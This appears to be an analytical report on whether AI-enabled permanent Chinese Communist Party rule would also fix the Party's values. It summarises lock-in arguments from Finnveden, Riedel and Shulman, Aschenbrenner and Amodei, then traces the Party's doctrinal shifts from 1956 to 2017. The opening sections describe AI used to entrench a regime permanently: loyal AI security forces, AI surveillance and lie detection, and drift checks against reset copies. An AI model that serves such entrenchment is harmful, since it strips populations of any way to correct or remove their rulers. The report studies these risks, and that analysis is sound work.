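# Whether permanent Communist Party rule in China would mean permanent values

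## The fear of permanent Party rule and the objection from history

The Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") has ruled the People's Republic of China since its leaders founded that state in 1949. It has kept the same name throughout, though it abolished private business in the 1950s and its rules have let business owners join since 2002.

Some people who write about artificial intelligence fear that advanced AI could make the Party's rule permanent. If it did, it is not obvious what else would become permanent. The Party would have been the same ruler whether it had acquired such AI in 1956 or in 2002, but it would have wanted quite different things done with the country's factories. A permanent government is frightening partly because its mistakes might last as long as it does, but a party that has already reversed itself on something as large as private property looks, at first sight,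 as if it could do so again.

### How the Party governs

The Party has about 100 million members and a hierarchy of increasingly small committees. On paper, the larger bodies elect the smaller ones. Every five years some 2,300 delegates meet in Beijing for a national congress and elect a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The Central Committee, which normally meets once or twice a year, elects the Politburo (24 people after the 2022 congress), the Politburo's Standing Committee (seven people) and the general secretary, who is the Party's top leader. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012. In practice, senior leaders choose most of the names in advance, and the larger bodies vote on lists with few or no spare candidates.

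The congress also amends the Party constitution, which is separate from the state constitution. It contains membership rules and procedures, but it opens with a long statement of the Party's official theory and goals, so amendments to that statement can show a change in the Party's direction.

China also has an ordinary government, with a premier, ministries, courts and a legislature, but the Party has authority over it. Party bodies operate within ministries, universities and most large companies, the Party chooses who fills the senior posts, and the armed forces answer to the Party before the state. Xi is also president of China, but his power comes from his Party post and from chairing the commission that commands the military. "Party rule" therefore means control of appointments, the armed forces and the final decision in any dispute, none of which depends on a particular economic policy.

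### What AGI and lock-in mean

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), is the most careful treatment of how AI could make a government permanent. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they do not think their argument requires it.

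Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution with AGI that already dominated the world militarily and economically could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. Written texts preserve values badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never saw. An institution with AGI could store whole artificial minds that understand its purposes and can judge new cases, and digital error correction would keep the copies exact. Every government so far has had to delegate work to people with desires of their own, but AI systems could do all the work the institution needs to survive, and it could check them against freshly reset copies whenever it suspected that their values had drifted. Its dominance would also let it watch everyone who might threaten it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would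 be feasible, assuming someone has solved the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, and they say rather little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is one of their examples. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who knows much more than anyone now alive and has watched millions of civilisations like this one.

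The philosopher Toby Ord had described lock-in, in *The Precipice* (2020), as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the change. For example, a security service could be staffed by AI systems whose builders gave them a strong aversion to any government but the present one. These systems would be physically able to install another government but would never do so. Whether change is "almost impossible" in that case depends on whether an ability that nobody will ever use counts as an ability. The definition by probability avoids this puzzle because it only requires an estimate of what will happen. Its drawback, which Finnveden and his co-authors admit, is that it puts a rash decision to freeze society in the same class as the settled view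 of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to hear a new one.

Defined this way, lock-in applies to a particular feature, and one feature can lock in while another stays open. Suppose the well-informed observer gives the Party one chance in ten of still ruling in 2500, then raises that to nine in ten after some event. Party rule is then locked in, or close to it. But the observer may have no better idea than before of what the Party will be trying to achieve in 2500.

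The phrase "lock-in" tends to blur the difference between permanent rule and permanent values. Permanent rule means that the same organisation keeps the power to decide indefinitely, whatever it decides, while permanent values means that whoever rules pursues the same goals indefinitely.

Permanent rule could exist without permanent values. The Party could be impossible to remove by revolt, invasion or election, while the seven members of its Standing Committee still rewrote its goals every few generations. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for such an institution, whose values can change only through the decisions of certain people. Values could also outlast any one government. The same work lists a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the aims that AI systems could preserve, and they could enforce that ban on successive governments for ten thousand years.

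The Party could also secure permanent rule while its values were still open to change, and those values could become permanent later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a group unsure of what it wants could begin by making society stable in other respects, then grow more settled in its values over hundreds of years. There might be no single moment at which the values locked in.

### The fear in its holders' own words

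Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to Aalborg University, which assigns his work as course reading, the company fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns. That June he released *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI could arrive by 2027. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence could "eliminate basically all historical threats to a dictator's rule". He argued that robotic police and soldiers would obey one leader perfectly, removing the risk of a coup, and that AI systems loyal to that leader would assess every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. With this power, the Party could "enforce the Party's conception of 'truth' totally and completely".

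Most of this concerns rule rather than values. Aschenbrenner mentions values in a parenthesis, adding "cf value lock-in" just after writing that dictators could "lock in their power", as though permanent power implied permanent values. A little later he writes of rulers who would lock in "their grand plan for humanity", but he does not discuss whether the same rulers might change the plan. A Party able to enforce its conception of truth completely could adopt a new conception the following year and enforce it just as completely.

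He says he fears dictators with superintelligence, but not merely for the usual reason that "our values are better". He supports freedom and democracy because, in his words, "I don't know what the right values are", and he would rather trust experiment, competition and the correction of errors. He therefore fears a world in which people can no longer find out that they were wrong.

Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which manages more than $1.5 billion according to Aalborg University. The 2024 text remains his main statement on the subject, though parts of it are now dated. When he wrote it, he rated China's best models as equal at most to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he had to persuade readers that China could compete at all. Two years later the American AI company Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition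 with China, estimated the American lead at "at least several months" and worried about losing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised this fear more often than anyone else of his standing in the industry. His fullest account is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He argues that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that AI would remove that limit. He describes fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that could read and make sense of all electronic communication, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice to whoever holds the other three. He ranks the Party first among the actors he worries about, with "hands down the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". He thinks this may even be the default outcome within China. Democracies and AI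 companies, including Anthropic, appear further down the list.

Amodei's fear applies even if the Party conquers no one. Several powers could hold each other in balance while each repressed its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with. This outcome is narrower than the global value lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry about most, where every powerful actor ends up with values from the same small set. If the Party were secure inside China but had strong rivals abroad, it could rule its subjects permanently without determining everyone else's future.

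Amodei calls AI-enabled repression "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". Reforming the Party, unlike overthrowing it, would change what it does while leaving it in power, and an optimist about the Party's history expects this to remain possible. Amodei gives reasons why subjects could not force either reform or overthrow, but he does not say whether the leaders could choose reform themselves.

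Amodei repeats the fear in his later statements and adds to it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, he writes of "deeper and potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression", in a sentence that begins with "if", and concludes that the most powerful nations had better be democracies. By September he had decided that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed slowing it down in three steps, the last of which was for democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. The slowdown had a limit, though. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei reasons there that Chinese projects would run risks with AI systems that American companies are trying to prevent,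 and that China could dominate democracies militarily. He does not mention in that passage how long the Party would rule, or to what end. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he again wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", while supporting export controls and cooperation with China on safety.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, finds the case for the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He mostly questions the military argument, including how a small lead in AI models would lead to domination when national power depends on so much else. But he also accuses Amodei of imagining "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution", in which AI transforms everything except the states that own it. His concern there is mainly whether governments would keep control of their AI, but the same objection applies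 to their aims. If AI overturns the economy, the army and the daily life of a billion people, it would be a little odd for the Party's aims to stay the same.

### The objection

The objection from history grants, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could keep the Party in power, and disputes what follows. The history in question is mostly the turn the Party took after the death in 1976 of Mao Zedong, its leader since before the founding of the People's Republic. It has four steps:

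1. The Party has changed its values while in power.
2. It could still do so with AI.
3. So permanent Party rule need not mean permanent values.
4. So the danger is smaller than feared.

Someone can accept step 1, the history, and still reject step 2. One commenter does this in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. The commenter cites China after Mao as the model of a country that changes its system while paying lip service to the old one, but expects the United States to be the country that does this next. The commenter's reason is that elections will give the United States a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future locks in, while China might not get any.

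Step 2 also depends on what "could" means. Suppose the Standing Committee of some future century is free to rewrite the Party's goals, but its members were screened for orthodoxy by the predecessors who gave them their seats, and the chance that they ever use this freedom is one in a hundred. The Party's values are then still open to change in Ord's terms, but locked in by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*. If "could" means only that nothing forbids a change, then step 3 is true but adds almost nothing, since permanent rule and permanent values were different things to begin with. To challenge Aschenbrenner or Amodei, the objector has to show that further change is reasonably likely, and the past supports that only if whatever caused the earlier changes would still operate in a country run with AGI.

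Step 3 is not enough to establish step 4, and how much more is needed depends on whose fear is at issue. The history is relevant to Aschenbrenner's fear, because he expects only free societies to correct their errors in the way that matters here. If the Party saw that Maoism had failed and gave it up, then a one-party state did some of that correcting. The history is much less relevant to Amodei's fear, which is about people who can neither escape a government nor make it stop. Those people would be no freer if the Party changed its goals every thirty years.

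## What counts as a change in the Party's values

The first step of the objection from history depends on what counts as a value. Someone who thinks the Party has only ever wanted power will call its reversal on private business a change of tactics, while someone who thinks it once wanted a classless society will say it gave up a value. The two can agree about every event since 1949 and still disagree about which of a ruling party's aims count as values.

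### Four levels

The Party's aims, teachings and actions can be sorted into four levels. The entries for 1956 and 2002 cover its treatment of private business.

| Level | What it is | In 1956 | In 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling aim | Keeping the Party's monopoly on political power | No other party may compete for power | The same |
| Substantive ends | What the Party wants to do with power | An industrial China without exploiting classes | Growth, higher living standards, national strength |
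| Doctrine | The official theory, in Party constitutions, congress reports and resolutions, that justifies ends and policies | The Party leads as the vanguard of the working class | The Party is the vanguard of the working class, the people and the nation |
| Policy | Laws, targets and orders | The state takes over private firms | Owners may keep their firms and join the Party |

It can be hard to tell a substantive end from a means of staying in power. If leaders want growth only because prosperous people seldom revolt, growth is a means, and they would drop it if they found an easier way to prevent revolts. Growth is an end if they would accept some extra risk of losing power for its sake. Leaders seldom face that choice openly, but Mao came close to it in 1966. In the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed capitalists inside the Party, he let young radicals overthrow many Party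 committees. He would hardly have done that if he had cared only about the security of Party rule, though concern for his own position within the Party could also explain it.

The Party's doctrine can also differ from the ends it pursues. Communism is still the "highest ideal and ultimate goal" in the current Party constitution, which the 2022 congress adopted (English text in Qiushi's *Constitution of the Communist Party of China*, 2023). Yet private firms contribute 60 percent of China's output and almost 90 percent of its new urban jobs, according to the political scientist Anthony Saich in *The Life of the Party* (2025), edited by Chiu, Kardon and Kelly. The leaders have announced no plan to abolish those firms. Conversely, a congress can add a leader's name to the doctrine without changing any ministry's targets.

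### Schurmann's two kinds of ideology

The American sociologist Franz Schurmann made a related distinction in *Ideology and Organization in Communist China* (1966). He defined "pure" ideology as theory (*lilun*), the unchanging world view of a class, and "practical" ideology as thought (*sixiang*), which people form by acting on the theory in their own circumstances and which keeps changing as they act. He classed Marxism-Leninism as pure ideology and Mao Zedong Thought as practical. The Party could therefore keep revising its practical ideology forever without changing its pure ideology, which would fit the suspicion that its values have stayed fixed beneath the changing slogans.

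Schurmann's distinction came from an analogy of Mao's, according to *On Mao's Self-Image as a Marxist Thinker* (Starr, 1977). In 1942 Mao compared Marxist-Leninist theory to an arrow and the Chinese revolution to its target. He criticised people who merely fondled the arrow as well as those who ignored it. The historian Frederic Wakeman objected in 1975 that Schurmann had misdescribed how the Chinese saw their own theory. In Wakeman's view, the distinction implied that they thought they had to import theory because they could not create it themselves.

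Starr agrees with Wakeman, and Mao's own remarks support this view. Mao told colleagues in 1956 that they were not obliged "to cook our mutton in the Marxist way", and two years later that the Chinese, like Lenin, had surpassed Marx by making a revolution. He thought *Das Kapital* was of limited use to China because Marx had based it on other countries' economies.

If Wakeman and Starr are right, Mao at least did not think theory was beyond his authority to rewrite. Successive congresses have chosen to keep the line about communism in the constitution, and a later one could choose not to.

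Schurmann's distinction also lies entirely within doctrine, since the Party teaches both kinds of ideology, and it does not explain what the leaders were trying to achieve. Starr comes closer to explaining this. He argues that Marx's central problem was the alienation of the industrial worker under capitalism, while Mao borrowed Marx's method to deal with his own central problem, the exploitation of poor peasants by landlords and of China by foreign powers. Saich similarly holds that the Party's founders looked to Marxism to make China wealthy and powerful, and that they would have applauded Xi's call for national rejuvenation. If so, national strength is one of the Party's oldest goals, and Xi's emphasis on it is less of a departure than Marxist texts alone would suggest.

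### A test and two hard cases

In this report, the Party's values have changed if it has changed what it counts as success or whose interests count. Finding a new way to achieve the same success for the same people is only a change of means. One way to test this is to ask whether the earlier leaders, with their goals unchanged, would have approved the new policy if they had known everything the later leaders knew about the economy, the population and the results of past policies. If they would have, only beliefs about the facts have changed.

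China's birth policy appears to have reversed. In September 1980 the Central Committee published an open letter asking Party members to have only one child, and local governments enforced the limit for decades with fines and, often, forced abortions and sterilisations. From January 2016 every couple could have two children. In May 2021 the Politburo raised the limit to three, and the state abolished the fines and began encouraging births.

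The Party's reasons for limiting births changed much less than the limits did. In *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, Deng (1979) presented population as an obstacle to modernisation. China had more than 900 million people, 80 percent of them peasants, and too little farmland. He argued that so many people would be hard to feed, educate and employ as long as production was poorly developed, and that the Party therefore had to greatly increase its efforts in family planning. The open letter of 1980 forecast that in thirty years the pressure would ease and a different policy would be possible. By 2021 the leaders feared an ageing population and a shrinking workforce. Faced with the same prospect, Deng could have raised the limit without giving up any of his stated goals.

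The Party also did not change its view of whose interests count. In both 1980 and 2021, its leaders decided how many children would serve national development and set the limit accordingly, without conceding that the decision belonged to the couple. The changes in birth policy therefore do not pass the test for a change of values, even though they altered family life more than almost any rewriting of doctrine has. A couple whom officials fined for a second child in 1990 may care very little that the Party's ends were the same when it began asking their daughter to have three.

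The admission of business owners is harder to judge. Jiang Zemin, who led the Party from 1989 to 2002, introduced the Three Represents in February 2000 and developed the formula in a speech on 1 July 2001. He said the Party must represent the most advanced productive forces, the most advanced culture and the fundamental interests of the great majority of the people. This let him propose admitting private business owners, whom the Party had formally barred in 1989. According to O'Neill's *Jiang welcomes rich to the party*, Jiang said it was wrong to judge people's politics by whether they owned property and how much.

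The congress of November 2002 amended the Party constitution to make the Party the vanguard of the Chinese people as well as the working class. The Mail & Guardian noted that it had previously been the vanguard "solely" of the working class. In Leninist theory, a vanguard is the organised minority that leads a class because it understands that class's interests better than the class does. Xinhua's *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2002) also calls the Party the vanguard of the nation. The congress opened membership to advanced people from any social group and dropped the word "revolutionary" from the description of who could join. The state broadcaster CCTV (2002) told viewers that the amendment redefined the Party's "fundamental identity".

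Some Party members thought so too, and were appalled. A group of them wrote a letter to Jiang and the Central Committee that went through the speech and defended the old class line on membership. Monthly Review published it in English. The Central Party School, which trains senior officials, replied that a party's aims make it a vanguard, not its members' backgrounds (Theuret 2008, *China. An ideological debate*). On this view nothing important had changed, since a business owner who shared the Party's aims was as good a member as a worker who did.

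But the reply abandons something Mao believed. In orthodox Marxism, people's interests follow from their relation to property, and a class of owners will eventually want what suits owners. In 1966, Mao would have refused Jiang's proposal even if he had known the growth figures for 2002, because he considered the return of such a class a failure, however rich it made the country. So the Party's values did change between Mao's last decade and 2002.

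Most of that change came before the Three Represents, however. The Party had measured success mainly by economic growth since 1978. By 2002 private business made up more than a third of the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Kicks Off Its Party Congress*. Leaders who already wanted growth and depended on private firms for it could let the owners of those firms join the Party without changing their goals. Jiang mostly changed doctrine, by giving the owners an official place among the people whose interests the Party claims to serve.

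The Party may have admitted owners in order to control them before they could organise on their own. Saich gives this some support. He describes large private companies as thriving or suffering "at the party's pleasure", and cites the technology entrepreneur Jack Ma as someone the Party put in his place. But letting owners prosper under supervision is still a different aim from abolishing them as a class, even if both policies keep the Party in power.

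### What has stayed the same

Through all this the Party has kept its monopoly on power. China has eight other legal parties, but they accept the Communist Party's leadership and may not compete with it.

The Party has also kept its organising principle, democratic centralism. Lower bodies obey higher ones, and individuals obey the collective. Members may debate a question until the leadership decides it, and then they must carry out the decision. Saich dates this structure to the late 1920s and finds that it has changed little since. The Cultural Revolution was an exception, because Mao's followers pushed aside the committees that members were supposed to obey, and Deng spent much of 1979 restoring the system. Democratic centralism constrains members much more than it constrains their leaders' aims. If the top leaders change those aims, members must follow, as they had to when the Party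 went from fighting capitalists to welcoming them.

Saich's list of enduring features is longer. He describes a party that relies on organisation and propaganda, considers itself infallible, answers to no social group, controls society, puts the collective before the individual, adapts to circumstances and wants to reshape the world order. Two of these features leave much room for change. Adaptability itself involves change, and Saich finds it surprising in a Leninist party. The Party has also had global ambitions since its foundation, but it once wanted a world revolution and now defends the nation-state.

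His point about social groups helps explain how the Party could redefine whom it represents. The Party lost its ties to urban workers in 1927 and did not rebuild them until 1949, yet it kept calling itself their representative. During those years most of its support came from peasants, and within a few years of victory it collectivized their land. Because the Party's claim to speak for a group never depended on that group's consent, it could fairly easily extend the claim to a larger group.

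The Party had made the larger claim before. In 1935, when it wanted allies against Japan, it called itself the vanguard of the whole nation as well as of the proletariat. The language of class later took precedence under Mao, but the national claim never disappeared. In *Jiang Zemin's speech on Party's 80th anniversary (part I)* (2001), Jiang divided the previous 160 years into one half in which China's rulers surrendered its sovereign rights and its people went hungry, and another in which the Party rescued the country. He said the people's most important conclusion was that without the Party there would have been no new China.

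Jiang's survey moves from the socialist transformation of the 1950s to the reforms of 1978 without mentioning the Cultural Revolution or the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at very rapid industrialisation. The Party has always reserved the right to decide what its past means, and its verdicts have changed. An official history of 1945 placed Mao at the centre of everything correct in the revolution. In 1981 the Central Committee held him responsible for grave errors but ranked his achievements above them, in a resolution printed in Beijing Review (1981). In his chapter of *The Life of the Party*, the political scientist Daniel Koss argues that leaders who purge mistakes from the record make it harder for their successors to learn from them.

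### The limits Deng set in 1979

Deng stated the fixed part most explicitly on 30 March 1979, in the speech that closed a long conference on Party theory. The previous winter, people in Beijing had begun putting up posters on what became known as the Democracy Wall. Deng at first approved, telling American and Canadian journalists in November that such posters were a good thing. In January, while planning the conference, he demanded that no topic be off limits, according to an official who later helped draft his speech. The University of Vienna's *The "Four Basic Principles"* quotes the official's memoir.

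By March petitioners were occupying offices and demonstrators were shouting slogans about hunger and human rights. One group had appealed to the American president, while others attacked Mao or declared capitalism superior. On 25 March Wei Jingsheng, an electrician, put up a poster warning that Deng himself was turning into a dictator. Police arrested Wei on 29 March, as another University of Vienna page on the poster records, and a court later gave him fifteen years. The day after the arrest Deng announced what he called the Four Cardinal Principles. China, he said, had to:

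1. stay on the socialist road;
2. maintain the dictatorship of the proletariat;
3. keep the Communist Party in the lead;
4. remain faithful to Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought.

Deng presented the Four Cardinal Principles as the precondition of modernisation. He admitted that the Party had made many errors but insisted that it had corrected each of them through its own organisation, and he argued that nobody should use them as a pretext for weakening it. Anyone who now cites the Party's turn away from Maoism as a reason for optimism is relying on the same record of self-correction that Deng used to justify forbidding challenges from outside.

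Some delegates disliked the speech and called the principles the "Four Cudgels". Hu Jiwei, the editor of the *People's Daily*, argued that Deng had misjudged the main danger, which came from Maoists who saw the new policies as a betrayal. Debate inside the Party soon almost stopped, and the principles went into the preamble of the 1982 state constitution.

Of Deng's four principles, only Party leadership has kept much the same content since. Deng explained the socialist road in terms of public ownership and pay according to work, and promised that China would never import the capitalist system. Private firms now produce most of China's output. He also said that an exploiting class would not re-emerge once it had been eliminated, but 23 years later his successors were recruiting business owners. The "dictatorship of the proletariat" became the "people's democratic dictatorship", the wording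 that *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, uses when it describes the constitution's ban on challenging the Party. Later congresses have added the theories of Deng, Jiang, Hu Jintao and Xi to Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought.

In March 2018 China's legislature moved Party leadership from the preamble of the state constitution into the body of the text. A new sentence in Article 1 describes it as "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics". Article 6 still bases the economy on public ownership, so the older meaning of socialism has not vanished. But if Party leadership is the main thing that makes China socialist, then almost any economic policy can count as socialist as long as the Party has chosen it. The amendment makes it easier for the leaders to change their goals without admitting a change of doctrine, and harder for anyone to criticize them in the name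 of socialism.

### Belief and useful language

Party leaders often have reasons to say things they do not believe. Deng's praise of the wall posters is a small example. He may have meant it and then changed his mind. The University of Vienna account also suggests that he may have wanted public criticism to weaken conservative opponents of his reforms, or to please the United States before it established full diplomatic relations with China. Even the official who took notes for the speech could say only that Deng had completely reversed his position.

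Leaders' statements are somewhat better evidence when they do not expect outsiders to hear them. In *The World According to Xi Jinping*, published in Foreign Affairs, former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd argues that Marxism-Leninism shapes how Xi sees the world. He cites the volume of Xi's theoretical writing and a 2013 speech to officials, leaked three months later, in which Xi warned that a regime's collapse often starts in the realm of ideas. Because the speech became public only through a leak, Xi's concern with ideology was probably not for show. But the speech does not settle what he believes, since a leader who privately doubted Marxism might still conclude that the Party could not survive without a shared creed.

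Loyalty is harder to fake when the loyal person suffers greatly for it. *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), by the political scientist Joseph Torigian, is a biography of one such person, Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun. He joined the revolution as a teenager, and in 1935 fellow Communists jailed him in a purge. Mao removed him from high office in 1962 over a novel about a dead comrade, and during the Cultural Revolution he suffered years of abuse and confinement. After his return in 1978 he ran the province of Guangdong and helped launch the special economic zones, where foreign firms could invest. He remained loyal to the Party throughout. The book's title comes from an inscription Mao wrote for him in 1943.

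All of this is hard to explain as careerism, although a disgraced official in Mao's China had no other career open to him and could return only by professing his loyalty. If Xi Zhongxun was sincere, he was devoted to the Party more than to any particular policy, since he served it both while it was abolishing private enterprise and while it was courting foreign investors. The ruling aim can therefore be a sincerely held value rather than a cover for personal ambition. That would make it harder to change than a policy that leaders follow only while it benefits them.

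It is less clear what the son took from this history. In an earlier article, *Historical Legacies and Leaders' Worldviews*, Torigian finds that Xi Jinping's youth helps explain both his idealism and his pragmatism, but that evidence of how it shaped his approach to political contradictions is ambiguous. The biography begins with a warning that competing versions of the Party's past are politically explosive. The father's life is now part of that past, and the son's admirers and critics both have an interest in how people tell it.

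Outsiders cannot see what leaders believe, but they can see whom leaders promote and punish, what they spend money on, and what they give up when two goals conflict. Doctrine matters even if the leaders who write it are insincere, because other people can hold them to it. In 2001, Jiang's critics quoted the Party's own rules against him. His side answered with more theory, and that summer the authorities also closed two Marxist journals that had attacked his speech.

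## How the Party moved from class struggle to economic growth

The Party's official term for what it considers the main problem in Chinese society is the "principal contradiction". In Marxist usage, a contradiction is a pair of opposed forces whose conflict drives a society to change. Mao taught in 1937 that one of a society's many contradictions governs the others, so a party that identifies the governing one knows what to work on first. Most Chinese have known the term since primary school, according to *'New Contradiction' keeps pace with times* (2017), an article from the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily.

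The principal contradiction is doctrine, so it does not prove what leaders want. But it is more informative than most doctrine, because officials are meant to use it to decide which goal gives way when two conflict. The Party has changed it three times since 1956.

| Stated in | The principal contradiction | Priority it implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The people's demand for rapid economic and cultural development, against an economy and culture that fall short of it | Industrialise and raise output |
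| 1957 to 1962 | The proletariat and the socialist road, against the bourgeoisie and the capitalist road | Class struggle, at first alongside faster growth and later ahead of it |
| 1981 | The people's growing material and cultural needs, against backward production | Economic construction, with all other Party work serving it |
| 2017 | The people's growing need for a better life, against unbalanced and inadequate development | Spread development more evenly and improve its quality |

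The Party made nearly the same statement in 1956 and 1981. It withdrew the 1956 correction before adopting it again in 1981, and the worst disasters of its rule came in between. The Xinhua article omits the 1956 statement and goes straight from the struggle against the bourgeoisie to the "historic policy shift" of 1981, so its readers would learn of only one correction.

### The victory of 1956

After taking power, the Party seized the largest firms, which had belonged to the old government and people close to it, but let smaller capitalists stay in business under growing restrictions. In 1952 the Central Committee decided on a gradual transition to socialism, which it expected to take about fifteen years, but most of it took less than four.

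Liu Shaoqi, Mao's second-in-command, reported in *The Political Report of the Central Committee* (1956) that state-owned industry's share of industrial output had risen from 26.3 percent in 1949 to 51.3 percent in 1955. The number of peasant households in farming co-operatives had grown from about 17 million in the first half of 1955 to 110 million, out of 120 million nationwide, by June 1956. Most remaining private industry and commerce had passed into joint ownership with the state, which paid the former owners interest on their investments and found jobs for those who could work.

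Liu was speaking to the Party's Eighth Congress, its first since taking power. It met from 15 to 27 September 1956, according to China Daily's *The 8th National Congress* (2010). He told the delegates that the question of who would win the struggle between socialism and capitalism in China "has now been decided". The congress accordingly declared that the conflict between workers and bourgeoisie was no longer the principal contradiction, and that the Party's chief task was now to develop production.

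This changed the Party's doctrine and priorities, but not necessarily its goals. Liu said that the Party had very nearly achieved a society without exploiting classes and could turn to its other goal, an industrial China. Anyone who shared the Party's 1949 goals and accepted his account of the facts could have agreed with him. The new line therefore depended on a factual claim about the strength of the bourgeoisie, and it lasted about as long as Mao accepted that claim.

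### Mao's reversal

In February 1957 Mao still seemed to accept it. In a speech that month, which readers knew only from summaries that spring, he classed the conflict between workers and the "national bourgeoisie", the capitalists who had co-operated with the Party, as a contradiction within the people. Such conflicts did not call for the methods the Party used on enemies. He then encouraged people outside the Party to criticise it, and some went much further than he had expected. In *Be Activists in Promoting the Revolution* (1957), a speech that October, Mao quoted them as telling the Party to "get off your sedan-chair" and said the Party had only just got on.

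The Party struck back in June with a campaign against "Rightists". On 7 October, in his *Talk in the Enlarged Third Plenary Session of the 8th Central Committee* (1957), Mao rejected the 1956 wording. He agreed with the congress that the Party had "fundamentally" resolved its conflict with the bourgeoisie, but said the conflict was not completely resolved. The primary contradiction, he said, was still between the bourgeoisie and the proletariat. He said he was stressing this now "because they wanted to rebel".

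Mao also asked his colleagues to keep the new formula out of the newspapers for the time being, because announcing it might cause trouble among the workers. The text of this talk is garbled in places and comes from a collection that Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, printed in 1969. But the Party soon stated the same formula in its public documents.

The Eighth Congress met again from 5 to 23 May 1958, and Liu announced the reversal of his own report. In Peking Review's *The Second Session of the Eighth National Congress* (1958), he states that the main contradiction "is and remains" the one between the proletariat and the bourgeoisie, although the congress had earlier declared otherwise. Twenty months before, he had reported that the landlords were gone as a class, except in a few localities, and that the capitalists were turning into working people. Now he counted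 two exploiting classes. The first consisted of anti-socialist Rightists, former landlords and other reactionaries, and the second of the national bourgeoisie "and their intellectuals".

A schoolteacher who owned nothing could belong to either class. Once class depended partly on opinions, the Party could no longer end the class struggle by taking property, because it had already taken most of it and was still finding enemies. Mao had told the October meeting that the campaign had identified 60,000 Rightists and would find 200,000 at most, but the final number was about 550,000.

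The evidence is mixed on whether the Party changed what it counted as success in 1957. Mao gave a factual reason for his reversal, the behaviour of the critics, and he still wanted China to industrialise. He might have wanted exactly what Liu had wanted in 1956 and disagreed only about how dangerous the bourgeoisie was. But doctrine had certainly changed, and so had the treatment of anyone officials could call bourgeois.

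### The Great Leap Forward

The same 1958 session that restored class struggle also adopted a plan for extremely fast growth, under which China would overtake Britain in the output of major industrial products in fifteen years or less. Mao had complained the previous October that someone had "swept away" his slogan of "greater, faster, better and more economical results", and the session revived it. The Great Leap Forward failed, but it was an attempt at development by people who believed that mass enthusiasm could replace capital and expertise.

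During 1958 officials merged the co-operatives into people's communes, which took over the peasants' land and labour, and often their cooking. Villagers left crops unharvested while they smelted steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on the inflated figures. In July 1959 the leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort, partly to correct these errors. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao turned the meeting against him and began a campaign against "Right opportunism" throughout the Party. According to the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981), the campaign cut short the correction of the errors and prolonged their effects.

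Those effects included the largest famine in recorded history. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. Yang Jisheng, a former Xinhua journalist who searched provincial archives, arrived at 36 million. The 1981 resolution gives no number. It refers to "serious losses to our country and people", which it attributes partly to natural disasters and to the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts. *Mao Zedong in Contemporary Chinese Official Discourse and History* (Dirlik, 2012) cites a report that the official Party history published in 2011 acknowledges more than 10 million deaths. Its drafters had negotiated over the text for some fifteen years.

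The Party changed its economic policy from the winter of 1960, cutting targets and repairing farm production. In January 1962, at a conference of 7,000 officials, it criticised itself for the Great Leap Forward. But that September Mao led the Central Committee to a stronger position on class struggle than it had taken in 1957, asserting that the bourgeoisie would survive throughout the historical period of socialism, try to return to power and corrupt the Party from within.

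Class struggle could now end only with communism. In 1956 Liu had used statistics on ownership to argue that the Party had won, but no statistics could prove that the bourgeoisie would never return. Mao made this move less than two years after the worst of the famine, which had changed the Party's economic policy without weakening his attachment to the doctrine.

### Living with a class label

During the land reform of the early 1950s, work teams went from village to village and labelled people as landlords, rich peasants, middle peasants, poor peasants or labourers. The label was based on what the family had owned before the reform, so it didn't change when the family lost its land. Children normally inherited it from their fathers. The "bad classes" of landlords and rich peasants were later grouped with counter-revolutionaries, Rightists and "bad elements" as the "Five Black Categories",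 as Hillman and Ji (2025) describe in *The Communist Party of China*. Propagandists called people in these categories "cow demons and snake spirits".

Even in 1956, the year of victory, Liu explained that former landlords and rich peasants could work in the co-operatives for equal pay, but "with different status". A bad class label could mean unpaid labour, regular reports to the village militia and a public beating whenever a new campaign needed targets. People with such a label could almost never attend university, join the army or become Party members. Parents of good class background were reluctant to let their daughters marry into these families because the grandchildren would inherit the label.

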